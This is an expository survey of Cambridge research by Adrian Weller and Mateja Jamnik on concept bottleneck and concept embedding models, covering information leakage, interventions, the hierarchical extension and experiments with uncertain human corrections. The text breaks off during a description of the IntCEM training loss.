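# Adrian Weller and Mateja Jamnik's research on concept-based interpretable models

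## Concept bottleneck models and the 2021 Cambridge test of them

Concept-based interpretable models are neural networks that first predict concepts, which are features of the input that a person can name and check, such as "has white wings" in a photograph of a bird or "bone spurs present" in an X-ray of a knee. They then use those concepts to predict the answer, such as the bird's species or the severity of the knee disease. A radiologist who doubts the answer can read the predicted concepts and correct any that are wrong. This isn't possible with an ordinary network, which goes from pixels to answer through layers of unnamed numbers.

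Adrian Weller and Mateja Jamnik, both at the University of Cambridge, have studied these models with students and collaborators since 2021. Weller is a Director of Research in machine learning and heads Safe and Ethical AI at The Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI, according to the university page *Adrian Weller* (2026). Jamnik is Professor of Artificial Intelligence in the Department of Computer Science and Technology, according to her university page, *Mateja Jamnik*. Their main co-author is Mateo Espinosa Zarlenga, who began a computer science PhD at Cambridge in 2021. Two other co-authors, Umang Bhatt (now an assistant professor at Cambridge) and Katie Collins (now at MIT), came from Weller's group.

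### How a concept bottleneck model works

The Cambridge work starts from a design by a group at Stanford and Google. In *Concept Bottleneck Models*, Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) revived an older idea with a simple method that can be applied to any neural network. They resize one layer to have exactly one unit per concept, and during training they penalise each unit when its value departs from the annotated value of its concept. The resulting concept bottleneck model (CBM) consists of a function *g* that maps the input *x* to concept values and a function *f* that predicts the label from those values alone, so the prediction is *f*(*g*(*x*)). Training requires a label *y* and concept annotations *c* for every example, but the trained model needs only the input.

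There are three ways to train the two functions, and most of what follows depends on the difference.

- Independent training fits *g* to the annotated concepts and, separately, fits *f* to predict the label from the annotated concepts.
- Sequential training uses exactly the same *g*, but fits *f* to the concept values that *g* predicts.
- Joint training fits both at once, by minimising *L*(label) + λ·*L*(concepts), where the first term measures error on the label, the second measures error on the concepts, and λ sets how much the concepts count.

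Joint training produces an ordinary network when λ is close to zero and approaches sequential training when λ is very large. In between, *g* can shift its concept predictions away from the true values whenever this reduces *f*'s label error by more than it increases the concept error, weighted by λ.

The main attraction of the design is that it allows intervention, in which a person replaces a predicted concept value and the model recomputes the label. Suppose a CBM predicts a bone spur and therefore severe arthritis, but a radiologist can see that the "spur" is a flaw in the image. The radiologist sets that value to "absent" and *f* produces a new grade. Koh and colleagues simulated this by replacing predicted values with the dataset's annotations. Correcting two concepts per X-ray cut the model's typical error from above 0.4 to about 0.3 of a grade, on a scale from 0 to 3.

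Koh and colleagues used two datasets, and the Cambridge group kept both. One holds 36,369 knee X-rays from the Osteoarthritis Initiative, each labelled with ten concepts that radiologists also use to assign the grade. The other, CUB, holds 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species and has become the standard test for these models. CUB's original annotators marked 312 attributes image by image. Koh and colleagues found the marks noisy, so they took a majority vote within each species and kept 112 concepts. If most crows in the data are marked as having black wings, every crow is labelled that way. The X-ray concepts vary from one image to the next even when the grade is the same.

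Models with the bottleneck lost little accuracy on these datasets. The joint model had a typical error of 0.418 on the X-rays, compared with 0.441 for an ordinary network, and it misclassified 19.9% of the birds, compared with 17.5% for the ordinary network.

That result is a little suspicious, because a list of named concepts may be incomplete, meaning that it lacks some of the information needed to predict the label. Whether CUB's list is incomplete depends on which annotations one uses. After the majority vote, each species has a unique list of concepts, so the list identifies the species perfectly. Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, instead trained several classifiers on the original image-by-image marks, and the best classifier identified the right species only 37.5% of the time. Those marks come from a single crowdworker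 per image, so 37.5% is a rough reference point and not a ceiling, but CBMs routinely exceed 70%.

One possible source of the surplus is leakage, which is information in a concept's representation, about the label or about other concepts, that the concept's true value does not contain. A "wing color" unit that is supposed to hold 0 or 1 can instead hold 0.83 or 0.87. *f* can learn to use that difference to tell one species from another, although a person would read both numbers as "probably yes".

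### One concept at a time

*Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021), by Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues, including Bhatt, Jamnik and Weller, tested whether CBMs meet three aims from Koh and colleagues' earlier paper. The aims were interpretability (one can tell which concepts matter for the label), predictability (one can predict the label from the concepts alone) and intervenability (replacing predicted concepts with true ones improves the prediction).

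Their best experiment is simple. They trained CBMs on the knee X-rays with a bottleneck of one concept instead of ten, and repeated this for each of the ten. One clinical feature gives only limited information about the overall grade. To measure how much, they built a "concept oracle", a predictor that receives only the true value of that concept. A CBM that uses the concept as intended should do about as well as the oracle. The figures are root mean square errors in the predicted grade, so lower is better.

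| Predictor | One concept (range over the ten) | All ten concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Joint CBM | 0.44–0.50 | 0.42 |
| Sequential CBM | 0.56–0.76 | 0.42 |
| Independent CBM | 0.58–0.79 | 0.44 |
| Concept oracle | 0.59–0.80 | 0.16 |

The joint model beats the oracle on every concept, often by a wide margin. The oracle already has the concept's true value, so the joint model cannot be doing better by detecting the concept more accurately. Its single unit must carry information about the grade that the concept does not contain. The best one-concept joint model, at 0.44, matches the ordinary network with no concepts, so its unit carries nearly all the information the network can extract. This is possible because the grade is a single number, which one unit can hold.

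With all ten concepts the order reverses, and the oracle does better, with an error of 0.16 against 0.42. Leakage is still present, but the oracle now receives true values for ten features that radiologists grade by, and together these nearly determine the grade. The CBMs have to estimate the same ten values from pixels, and they make mistakes. The independent model uses the same *f* as the oracle, so the whole gap between its 0.44 and the oracle's 0.16 comes from errors in the concept values that *g* supplies.

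Margeloiu and colleagues also compared how much weight different predictors gave to each concept on CUB. If joint training preserved the meaning of the concepts, the joint model's weights should resemble the oracle's. On a measure where 1 is perfect agreement, the sequential model scored 0.47 against the oracle and the joint model 0.24. The joint model's weights are therefore a poor guide to which concepts matter for a species.

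The strength of the leakage in a joint model depends on λ, as the Cambridge researchers acknowledged. They used the values Koh and colleagues had chosen, which makes it a fair test of the published models, but it does not show what a heavier penalty on concept errors would do.

They concluded that joint training was at fault and that independent training might be the only scheme to meet all three aims. They reported that the sequential model, whose *g* is trained without the label, did about as well as the oracle and no better. This seems slightly too kind, because in their own figures the sequential model had a lower error than the oracle on nine of the ten concepts, though by small margins, and tied on the tenth.

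Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues at Harvard explained why in the same year. In *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (2021), they trained a sequential CBM to classify handwritten digits as odd or even, using two concepts: "is a four" and "is a five". Neither the training data nor the test data contained any fours or fives. Both concepts were therefore false for every image, so their true values were useless and *f* should have been right half the time. It was right 69% of the time because *g* outputs a probability that depends on how far an image lies from the boundary between, for example, "four" and "not four". Some digits look more like a four than others do, so the probability carries information about which digit it is, and *f* learned to use it.

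Leakage therefore requires only continuous concept values and an *f* that has learned from them, even without joint training. Independent training produces the same *g* as sequential training, so the concept values still contain the extra information. But its *f* is trained only on true annotations, so it has had no opportunity to learn to use that information.

The problem is worse when the concept set is incomplete. Mahinpei and colleagues built an artificial task with three independent yes-or-no concepts, where the label is "yes" if at least two of them are, and gave a joint CBM only two of the three. A predictor with the true values of those two scored 0.875 on a measure where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. The CBM scored 0.999 because the numbers it passed to *f* for those two concepts also contained information about the third.

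### Which models respond to correction

For the third aim, intervenability, Margeloiu and colleagues relied on curves reproduced from the 2020 paper. They write in the text that joint and sequential models respond worse to interventions than independent ones, but in the figure caption they write that these models respond better.

Koh and colleagues found that the independent model had the lowest error once all ten X-ray concepts had been replaced with true values. They also found interventions more effective on independent models for the bird task. They explained that *f* receives true concept values when a person intervenes, which matches how the independent *f* was trained. The other two models trained *f* on predicted values, which follow a different distribution.

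The other models can sometimes be corrected too. On the X-rays, interventions considerably helped the sequential model and the joint model with λ = 1. When Koh and colleagues lowered the joint model's λ to 0.01, supplying the true concept values slightly increased the error. The published joint model for CUB also uses λ = 0.01, and correcting it brought no improvement. Corrections did help when *f* received probabilities instead of raw scores, but this change raised the error before any correction from 19.9% to 22.4%.

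Independent training also has a drawback, which is that without correction the independent model misclassified 24.0% of the birds, about four points more than the joint one. A designer in 2021 had to choose between the more accurate model and the more correctable one. The Cambridge group proposed the concept embedding model the following year to try to avoid this choice.

### Where in the image a concept comes from

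A concept value might also be correct for the wrong reason. Margeloiu and colleagues checked for this with saliency maps, which mark the pixels that most affect a given output. For "wing pattern", the maps highlighted the whole bird. For "leg color", three saliency methods failed to pick out the leg. The maps were as diffuse with independent training as with joint training. Margeloiu and colleagues could still say that independent training might meet all three aims, because they defined interpretability by which concepts matter for the label, not which pixels matter for a concept.

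They suggested that existing saliency methods, including those they used, might be ill-suited to CBMs. That doubt was reasonable, but their finding has held up. In *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Concept Bottleneck Models Through End-to-End Explanation* (2023), Furby, Cunnington and colleagues repeated the test on CUB with a different technique. The pixel it identified as most relevant was still around 100 pixels from the correct body part on average, in images 299 pixels wide. The average distance for the main method in the 2021 paper was about a third larger.

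*Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?* (Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2024), a follow-up co-authored by Jamnik but not Weller, examines "locality", the property that a concept prediction depends only on the region where the concept is visible. Locality is separate from leakage, which concerns what information a concept's value carries, not where in the image it came from. For their main test on photographs, the researchers covered parts of the image instead of using saliency maps, and measured how much the predicted concept changed. On CUB, covering the relevant body part changed a standard CBM's concept prediction by 0.113 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1, while covering an unrelated part changed it by 0.107. The model still predicted the colour of a bird's tail when the tail was blacked out.

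This may be partly a defect of the data rather than of CBMs. Raman and colleagues also made artificial images of triangles and squares in which the shape at one position gives no information about the shape at another. On these images, covering the relevant shape moved the prediction by 0.50 and covering an irrelevant one moved it by only 0.05, which is much closer to the desired behaviour. Pixel changes designed to fool the network could still completely reverse a prediction without touching the relevant shape, but that is a far harsher test, which many kinds of deep networks fail.

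The CUB labels are a large part of the problem. After the majority vote, a photograph of a bird with hidden legs has the same "leg color" label as every other photograph of its species, so a network can score perfectly on concepts by recognising the species from whatever is in view. Saralajew and colleagues found that the voted labels match the annotations of individual images for only about 82% of image-concept pairs. A model with 95% concept accuracy on the voted labels is therefore predicting many features that aren't visible in the photographs.

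They also trained a model that computes each concept from a single small patch of the image, so they could check exactly where the evidence lies. Under the voted labels, the deciding patch for concepts about the body fell near the right spot 18% of the time, and the model often used the head in place of other parts. Under image-by-image labels, the figure rose to 46%, although it stayed below 10% for tails and legs. *Can we Constrain Concept Bottleneck Models to Learn Semantically Meaningful Input Features?* (2024) similarly reports that CBMs can learn to use the right parts of an image when the training data do not always show the same concepts together.

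Better labels would therefore address much of the complaint about wings and legs, but not the result of the one-concept test. The knee X-rays already had concepts annotated image by image, and the joint model still encoded the grade in a unit that was supposed to represent a single clinical feature.

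## The 2022 concept embedding model and its claim to combine accuracy with interpretability

Choosing between an accurate model and a correctable one is hardest when the concept set is incomplete, because a bottleneck with one number per concept must then either lose some of the information the label depends on or encode it in the concept values as leakage.

One obvious remedy is a Hybrid CBM, whose bottleneck also contains spare units that aren't tied to any concept and can learn whatever reduces the label error. Mahinpei and colleagues had tried this on their task with three independent concepts, hoping that a spare unit would represent the missing concept and the units for the other two would represent only those concepts. The spare unit didn't represent the missing concept consistently across training runs, and it sometimes also contained information about the two annotated concepts.

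Spare units restore accuracy, but they also let the label predictor bypass the concepts. When a person corrects a concept, the spare units still hold the network's original evidence, so the predicted label may barely change.

Espinosa Zarlenga, Barbiero and colleagues (2022), in *Concept Embedding Models*, proposed adding capacity to the bottleneck without adding a path that bypasses the concepts. Jamnik and Weller were among the twelve authors. Their concept embedding model (CEM) represents each concept by a vector (a list of numbers), and every number in the bottleneck belongs to some concept. They claimed that this design goes beyond the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability.

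### How the model works

For an input *x*, such as a photograph, the CEM makes its prediction in five steps.

1. An ordinary image network turns *x* into a list of numbers, *h*.
2. For each concept, two small layers compute two vectors from *h*. The vector *c*⁺ represents the concept as present and *c*⁻ represents it as absent. In the photograph experiments each had 16 numbers.
3. A scoring function takes both vectors and outputs *p*, the probability that the concept is present. All concepts share one scoring function, which saves parameters.
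4. The model mixes the two vectors in proportion to that probability: *ĉ* = *p*·*c*⁺ + (1 − *p*)·*c*⁻.
5. It joins the mixed vectors of all the concepts end to end, and a single linear layer predicts the label from the result.

Training uses the same loss as a joint CBM, *L*(label) + α·*L*(concepts), with α in place of λ. The second term compares each *p* with the annotation.

Suppose that, for one photograph, the concept "has white wings" has the embeddings *c*⁺ = (2, 0) and *c*⁻ = (0, 1), and the model sets *p* = 0.1. The mixture is 0.1·(2, 0) + 0.9·(0, 1) = (0.2, 0.9). An expert sees that the wings are white and sets *p* to 1, which changes the mixture to (2, 0). If the linear layer gives the mixture's two numbers weights of 1 and −1 for some white-winged species, the concept's contribution to that species' score rises from −0.7 to 2.

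Both vectors come from *h*, so they differ between photographs. Setting *p* to 1 selects the "present" vector for this bird, but another bird with white wings might have (1.5, 0.4) instead. The concept term in the loss acts on *p* alone, so training does not penalise a vector for also containing other information.

### Practising interventions during training

A CEM trained in this way mostly predicts labels from mixtures of each concept's "present" and "absent" vectors. When a concept's predicted probability is intermediate, the label error adjusts both vectors at once, so the "present" vector alone may not lead to a good prediction when an expert selects it.

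The researchers therefore added RandInt, a training procedure that has a 0.25 probability of replacing each *p* with its annotated value, independently for each concept. When it does, the mixture is exactly the correct vector, and the label error adjusts only that vector. The linear layer also trains on the kind of input it will receive when a person intervenes, which is the advantage that independent training gives a CBM.

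On CUB, raising the probability of these random interventions slightly lowered accuracy when nobody corrected the model, but made corrections much more effective. The benefit levelled off at a probability of around 0.25. RandInt helped ordinary CBMs much less, with small gains on CUB and some harm on CelebA, a dataset of celebrity faces. In a CBM, overwriting the single number that represents a concept removes everything the unit carried, so if the concept set is incomplete, the label predictor may learn to rely on that concept less.

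### Accuracy

The 2022 experiments used three artificial tasks and two sets of photographs.

- In XOR, the input is two numbers between 0 and 1, the concepts are whether each exceeds 0.5, and the label is whether exactly one of them does.
- In Trigonometry, the concepts are the signs of three hidden numbers, and the label is whether the first two add up to more than zero.
- In Dot, there are two hidden arrows. The concepts are whether each points broadly towards a reference direction, and the label is whether the arrows point broadly the same way as each other.
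- CUB had its usual 112 concepts and 200 species.
- For CelebA, the researchers took eight yes-or-no attributes and made each combination a class, which gives 256 classes. They supplied only six attributes as concepts, so someone who knew all six would still have four classes to choose from.

The table gives task accuracy in per cent. The CBM here is jointly trained, with one probability per concept.

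| Task | Network without concepts | CBM | Hybrid CBM | CEM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XOR | 99.3 | 51.4 | 99.2 | 99.2 |
| Trigonometry | 98.5 | 98.4 | 98.7 | 98.4 |
| Dot | 97.6 | 48.2 | 96.7 | 97.1 |
| CUB | 73.4 | 73.0 | 70.7 | 77.1 |
| CelebA | 26.8 | 25.1 | 30.2 | 30.6 |

The CEM beat the CBM by 49 points on Dot and beat the network without concepts by 3.8 points on CelebA. In their text, the researchers put these gains at up to 45 points and 5 points, which doesn't quite match their table. All the concept-based models predicted the concepts themselves about equally well.

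The largest gains come partly from the linear final layer. In XOR, the two concepts determine the label exactly, so the concept set is complete. The CBM does no better than chance because no linear layer can compute "exactly one of these" from two numbers. A CBM with a more flexible final layer could solve the task without any vectors. Dot is similar, in that a non-linear predictor given the true values of its two concepts could reach 75% accuracy. On Trigonometry, where the concepts are insufficient, the ordinary CBM matched the CEM by leaking extra information through its probabilities. A version restricted to zeros and ones scored only 77.8%.

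On CUB, the network without concepts scored about nine points lower in the CEM paper than in Koh and colleagues' experiments, which used a different underlying image network. The CEM's lead of nearly four points is therefore over a fairly weak baseline. CelebA is better evidence for the design, although the Hybrid CBM did about as well there. The CEM was supposed to differ from the Hybrid CBM in how it responded to correction.

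### Interventions

The researchers corrected randomly chosen concepts in growing numbers, using the dataset's annotations in place of an expert's judgment. The corrections barely improved the Hybrid CBM's accuracy. After several corrections, it was less accurate than even the ordinary CBMs, which had started from lower accuracy on CelebA. The CEM's accuracy improved greatly with corrections, and on CelebA it stayed far above that of CBMs trained in any of the three ways.

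On CUB, however, jointly and independently trained CBMs tended to gain more from correct interventions than the CEM. According to the 2022 paper's abstract, the effect of interventions on CEMs "surpasses that in standard concept bottleneck models". This held for the incomplete concept set but not the complete one.

An independent test four years later found much the same pattern. In *Measuring What Matters*, Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues (2026) used a known rule to generate pictures of two types of fictional robots, so that they could control which concepts were missing. For the incomplete set, they replaced the concept "pointy or flat feet" with six specific foot shapes. In the test, 40% of the robots had a foot shape not among the six. Accuracy is again in per cent.

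| Concept set | Model | No corrections | All concepts corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | CBM | 84.5 | 92.0 |
| Complete | CEM | 84.2 | 89.2 |
| Incomplete | CBM | 77.6 | 85.7 |
| Incomplete | CEM | 85.8 | 87.6 |

With an incomplete set of concepts, the CEM starts eight points ahead of the CBM, which supports the 2022 paper's central claim. But correcting every concept adds less than two points to the CEM's accuracy, compared with eight for the CBM, and the CEM ends no better than a network without concepts, which scored 88%. The CEM's vectors contained the missing information. A separate classifier trained on robots with unfamiliar feet could identify from the vectors whether those feet were pointy or flat with 99% accuracy. The CEM's own label predictor could make little use of this information because it had trained only on the familiar shapes.

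Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues also simulated mistaken experts by setting concepts to the wrong value. This only crudely approximates real human uncertainty, which the Cambridge group studied the following year. Ordinary CBMs lost accuracy quickly, while the CEM's accuracy declined only after a few errors. The researchers suggested that the "incorrect" vector still contains task information that the label predictor can use, and they presented this robustness as a reason to trust the model.

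If they are right, the robustness has a drawback. Suppose an expert tells the model that a bird's wings are not white. The CEM switches to *c*⁻ for that concept, but *c*⁻ also comes from the photograph and may still contain evidence for a white-winged species. That evidence protects the label when the expert is wrong but works against the correction when the expert is right. The expert also can't assume that the label now depends on the concept being absent.

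### What the vectors contain

The claim that CEMs are interpretable rests largely on a measure that the same researchers devised, the concept alignment score. It tests whether inputs with similar representations of a concept also have the same annotation for it. For each concept, an algorithm sorts the test examples into clusters using only that concept's representation. The homogeneity of the clusters is

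*h* = 1 − *H*(concept | cluster) / *H*(concept),

where *H*(concept) is the entropy of the concept's annotations, a measure of how uncertain one is about them, and *H*(concept | cluster) is the uncertainty that remains once one knows which cluster an example is in. If every cluster contains only birds with white wings or only birds without them, *h* is 1. If the clusters reveal nothing about white wings, *h* is 0. With *k* concepts and a set *R* of cluster counts, the score averages over both:

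CAS = (1/|*R*|) Σ_{ρ∈*R*} (1/*k*) Σ_*i* *h*_*i*(ρ),

where *h*_*i*(ρ) is the homogeneity for concept *i* with ρ clusters. The researchers began with two clusters and went up in steps of 50.

The CEM scored 86.1% on CUB and 79.5% on CelebA, compared with 80.8% and 75.6% for the CBM. On the artificial tasks, it scored about the same as the CBM or higher. This is reasonable evidence that one can recover a concept from its vector, but not that the vector contains only that concept.

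Suppose, as an extreme case, that the vector for "has white wings" contained only the bird's species. With enough clusters to separate the species, every cluster would be uniform with respect to CUB's voted labels for white wings. *h* would then be 1, indicating perfect alignment, even though the vector contained the whole answer to the classification task.

In the experiment, the network trained without any concepts scored 82.1 on CUB, higher than the CBM. The researchers' explanation was that many CUB concepts occur only in certain species, so representations that separate species also separate concepts.

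They also reported that the Hybrid CBM had the least faithful representations. This is true on the artificial tasks, but on CUB and CelebA the Hybrid CBM scored higher than the ordinary CBM. The comparison with the CEM is also somewhat unequal, because they counted all of the Hybrid CBM's spare units as part of every concept's representation. On CUB, this gives the Hybrid CBM 1,681 numbers per concept, while the CEM has 16.

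Other measures rank the models differently. *Concept Labels Are Not Enough* (2025) reports that on CUB, CEMs have higher concept and task accuracy than CBMs but a lower score for "concept integrity", a measure of how the representation is organised. *Towards Robust and Reliable Concept Representations* (2025) describes a CEM variant that improves the alignment score but scores worse on a measure of impurity, a result the paper attributes to correlated concepts.

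The 2022 results show that the vectors contain information beyond their own concepts. The CEM scored 99.2% on XOR with a linear final layer, which adds up one contribution from each concept's vector. If each vector depended only on its own input number, the sum could be right for at most three of the four combinations of concepts, or 75%. At least one vector must therefore have contained information about the other concept, which is leakage by definition.

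On CUB, the vectors for "has white wings" formed two large groups, one for birds with white wings and one for birds without. Each group contained smaller clusters of birds of the same species. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues saw this as a sign of meaningful structure, and it may be, but it also means that the vector for one wing colour carries information about the species label.

Another of their experiments can be read in the same two ways. They trained a CEM and a Hybrid CBM on only 28 of CUB's 112 concepts, then trained simple linear classifiers to predict the other 84 from each model's bottleneck. The classifiers were right 94.33% of the time with the CEM and 91.83% with the Hybrid CBM. The researchers concluded that the CEM's representations were considerably more interpretable. They are more useful for predicting the missing concepts, but a person who reads the CEM's 28 probabilities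 does not see the information about the other 84, which the label predictor has access to.

A CEM's explanation is its list of probabilities, but it computes the label from the vectors. Two birds with identical probabilities can therefore receive different labels, and the list won't show why. For this reason, Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues argue in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025) that CEMs favour accuracy over interpretability rather than escape the trade-off between them.

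### Giving names to the extra information

One way to deal with unnamed information in a vector is to identify it and turn it into further concepts. Hill, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026) take this approach in *Hierarchical Concept-Based Interpretable Models*, presented at the machine learning conference ICLR. Weller was not an author.

They were addressing two limitations of the CEM. It needs annotations for every concept at every level of detail, and it treats concepts as a flat list, so nothing in its structure connects "contains vegetables" with "contains onions". Earlier evidence suggested that CEMs don't reliably learn such connections on their own. In *Understanding Inter-Concept Relationships in Concept-Based Models*, Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2024) trained CEMs on coloured digits in which each digit always had the same colour. A digit's vector should then have been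 most similar to the vector for its colour, but for 13% of the concepts, on average, the closest match was a different vector.

In a procedure they call Concept Splitting, Hill and colleagues first train an ordinary CEM on coarse concepts. They then collect its vectors for one concept and split them into two groups, according to whether the CEM predicts that the concept is present in the image. On each group they train a sparse autoencoder, a network that learns to rebuild each vector from a few features out of a large dictionary, here about 32 out of 12,288. Each feature is a candidate sub-concept. Among images with vegetables, for example, one feature might be active only when there are onions. The active features become new labels for the training images, without any extra human annotation.

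A hierarchical concept embedding model (HiCEM) learns from the new labels. Its "present" vector for a concept is a sum of sub-concept vectors, each weighted by that sub-concept's probability, and its "absent" vector has the same form. An expert can correct both concepts and sub-concepts. Marking "contains onions" as present also marks "contains vegetables" as present and sets the probabilities of the other vegetables to zero. The last step is odd because a kitchen can contain both onions and carrots.

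In one of their tasks, each image contains two handwritten digits from 0 to 6, the label is their sum, and the only concepts are whether each digit is greater than 3. If all digits are equally common, knowing the true values of both concepts allows at most about 27% accuracy. The CBM reached 23% and the CEM 92%, so most of the CEM's accuracy came from information in its vectors that the two concepts do not contain. Concept Splitting recovered much of this information as readable sub-concepts such as "the top digit is 6".

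Across five datasets, the HiCEM predicted the discovered sub-concepts with an average score of 0.85 to 0.93, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. Without labels from Concept Splitting, the same architecture scored 0.73 to 0.88. These averages cover only the discovered features that matched one of the annotations Hill and colleagues had held back, with a score above 0.7. They dropped the rest from the evaluation and from the HiCEM's training. A user without such annotations would have to look at example images to sort the useful features from the meaningless ones.

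ImageNet contains over a million photographs but no concept annotations, so they asked 20 people, mostly students, colleagues, friends and family, to judge sub-concepts that a language-and-image model had named automatically. Participants accepted the name as an example of the parent concept, or as the same thing, 67.9% of the time, compared with 4.0% for random words. They agreed that an image showed the named sub-concept 54.8% of the time, compared with 0.9% for random images. Both results are far above chance, but participants did not agree that the name fit the image in 45.2% of cases, and the problem could be either the sub-concept or its automatic name.

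The extra detail had little effect on accuracy, as the HiCEM stayed within two points of the CEM on every dataset. On CUB, the HiCEM scored 74%, the CEM 76% and a network without concepts 80%. The CEM had outperformed such a network in 2022, but it did not in this newer set-up, which used a stronger image network and only 32 coarse concepts. Correcting sub-concepts often improved label predictions, and on CUB and a set of computer-generated kitchens it helped the HiCEM more than a CEM with the same sub-concepts. Correcting some sub-concepts had no effect or slightly lowered accuracy.

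The same three researchers have since extended the method to more levels, so that "contains fruit" can lead to "apple" and then to "red apple". In *Digging Deeper* (Hill, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik, 2026), they report task accuracy within about one point of the two-level model's. On a new set of kitchen images, the model predicted third-level concepts with a score of 0.79, compared with 0.80 for the second level.

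## What happens when real, uncertain people correct the concepts

Most experiments with these models use the dataset's annotations in place of an expert, and so assume that the expert is always right and certain. A real radiologist may be unsure whether an X-ray shows a lung lesion, and a branch may hide a bird's tail from anyone trying to describe it. Collins, Raman and colleagues (2023), in *Human Uncertainty in Concept-Based AI Systems*, called this ideal expert an "oracle" and tested what happens when the person can be wrong or unsure. Weller, Jamnik and Espinosa Zarlenga were among the nine authors.

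### Entering a probability

The model predicts each concept as a probability, so a person who is unsure can replace it with their own probability instead of a 0 or a 1. In a CBM, the new number goes straight to the label predictor. In a CEM, it sets the proportions in which the model mixes the concept's "present" and "absent" vectors.

In the earlier example of the white-winged bird, an expert who entered 1 raised the concept's contribution to the species' score from −0.7 to 2. An expert who is only 70% sure enters 0.7, which gives 0.7·(2, 0) + 0.3·(0, 1) = (1.4, 0.3). With the same weights of 1 and −1, the contribution is 1.1, so the score still rises, but by less.

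A CEM should work this way, but it gets little training in doing so because the random interventions during training always use 0 or 1.

### Simulated doubt

Collins and colleagues began with artificial uncertainty that they could control. Each example in their dataset, UMNIST, has ten images of handwritten zeros and ones. The concepts are whether each digit is a one, and the label is the number of ones. A setting δ between 0 and 1 controls the uncertainty. The researchers draw a zero's concept value at random between 0 and δ, and a one's between 1 − δ and 1. They also blend each image with the opposite digit in the same proportion, so the image for a zero with the value 0.3 is a mix of 70% zero and 30% one.

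CBMs and CEMs trained on certain labels gained much less from uncertain corrections than from certain ones, and the CEM performed particularly poorly at δ = 0.6. At that setting, a zero's value is drawn evenly from 0 to 0.6, so about one in six is above 0.5, meaning the simulated person leans towards the wrong digit. High values of δ therefore test how the models handle mistaken corrections as well as uncertain ones.

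The researchers corrected half the concepts and compared CEMs trained on labels with different levels of uncertainty (δ). When the corrections were uncertain (δ of 0.4 or 0.6), CEMs trained at 0.2 or 0.4 did better than one trained on certain labels. The training level didn't have to match the test level, which is useful because a designer won't know in advance how unsure users will be. But too much uncertainty in training hurt performance.

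They found a similar benefit on CheXpert, a set of chest X-rays, after adding the same kind of simulated uncertainty. CheXpert also has real "uncertain" marks on about 5% of its annotations, but training on them made little difference. At test time, entering an uncertain finding as a value above 0 worked better than entering it as 0, probably because this distinguished "uncertain" from "absent".

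### What "probably" means

CUB's original annotators rated their certainty as "guessing", "probably" or "definitely", giving one rating for each group of related concepts, such as all the possible beak shapes. These ratings must be converted into probabilities before a model can use them, and Collins and colleagues found that the results depended heavily on how they did the conversion.

They first varied the number that stands for "probably". This sometimes dramatically changed the CEM's accuracy after corrections, even though the annotators' answers stayed the same.

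They then varied how they spread an annotator's doubt over the options. An annotator who thinks a beak is "probably" dagger-shaped may be undecided between "dagger" and "pointed" but certain that it isn't rounded. A narrow reading gives, say, 70% to "dagger", 30% to "pointed" and nothing to the rest. A broad reading gives every shape some probability, which could make corrections substantially less useful, probably because it makes people seem less sure than they were.

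Accuracy was also much higher when the researchers entered the average answer for the species instead of one annotator's answer for one photograph. This is probably partly because a species average, like CUB's voted labels, gives the model a clue to the species even when the feature is not visible in the photograph. Still, models trained on these averages handled the uncertain answers of individual annotators better.

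### Asking people for probabilities

To avoid guessing what "probably" means, Collins and colleagues built an interface called UElic. It shows a photograph and a group of options, such as wing colours. The user picks the plausible ones and drags a bar for each to show how likely it is.

The researchers recruited 89 people through Prolific, a website for paid research participants. Each person annotated all 28 groups of concepts for two birds, which gave 4,984 annotations. The resulting dataset, CUB-S, is deliberately hard, because about half of the photographs shown were ones that both CBMs and CEMs had misclassified in all four of their training runs.

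The researchers checked whether participants were well calibrated, meaning that things they call 70% likely are true about 70% of the time. They measured the average gap between stated probability and actual frequency. Most participants did reasonably well, and a few did very badly. But the typical score makes participants look better calibrated than they were, because it includes many easy, correct answers of 0%, such as for purple plumage.

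Options that people gave a small probability tended to be true more often than they had said, and options they gave a large probability tended to be true less often. This is probably because people save effort by leaving unlikely options at 0 and rounding likely ones up to 100, which were the two most common answers. Answers also peaked at 50, the interface's default setting, so some of those may not express an opinion.

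The "right" answers in this check were averages over each species, so a participant who accurately described an unusual bird would count as wrong. The researchers avoided calling these averages the definitive truth. They also checked annotations by hand and found real mistakes. For example, participants rarely chose the obscure colour "buff", even where it was correct.

The CEM performed poorly when the researchers entered these answers as corrections. They chose the concepts either at random or with "Skyline", a rule that looks up the correct species and the person's answers in advance, then picks the concept whose answer most raises the probability of that species. No real user could follow this rule, so it serves as an approximate upper limit. Even with Skyline, some answers turned a correct prediction into a wrong one. Models trained on CUB's older uncertainty ratings recovered only part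 of the lost performance.

This is good evidence that a CEM built for answers given with certainty handles people's real answers badly, but weaker evidence about how well people and models would work together. The participants were crowdworkers, not bird experts. The researchers collected their answers first and fed them to the models afterwards, so no participant could look at a prediction, decide which concept seemed wrong, or reconsider an answer after seeing its effect.

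### Learning which concepts to ask about

Some concepts are more useful to ask about than others, and another Cambridge paper, *Learning to Receive Help* (Espinosa Zarlenga, Weller and colleagues, 2023), uses this. It argues that CBMs often respond poorly to corrections because their training doesn't reward them for responding well. Training with random interventions, as the CEM does, is a partial remedy, but it penalises a wrong label equally whether the model has received one correction or twenty.

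Their intervention-aware concept embedding model (IntCEM) adds to a CEM a small network, called the policy, that chooses which concept to ask about next. Each training step simulates a short consultation.

1. The training procedure corrects a random starting set of concepts, including each group with a probability of 0.25.
2. The policy reads the concept vectors and the record of what has already been corrected, and picks another concept.
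3. The procedure enters the annotated value for that concept and mixes its vectors again.
4. Steps 2 and 3 repeat *T* times, where *T* is a random number that is at most 6 by the later stages of training.

The loss has three parts:

*L* = λ_roll·*L*_roll + *L*_pred + λ_concept·*L*_concept.

The last part is the usual penalty for wrong concepts. The middle part compares the label error before the consultation, *E*_start, with the error after it, *E*_end:

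*L*_pred = (*E*_start + γ^*T*·*E*_end) / (1 + γ^*T*).

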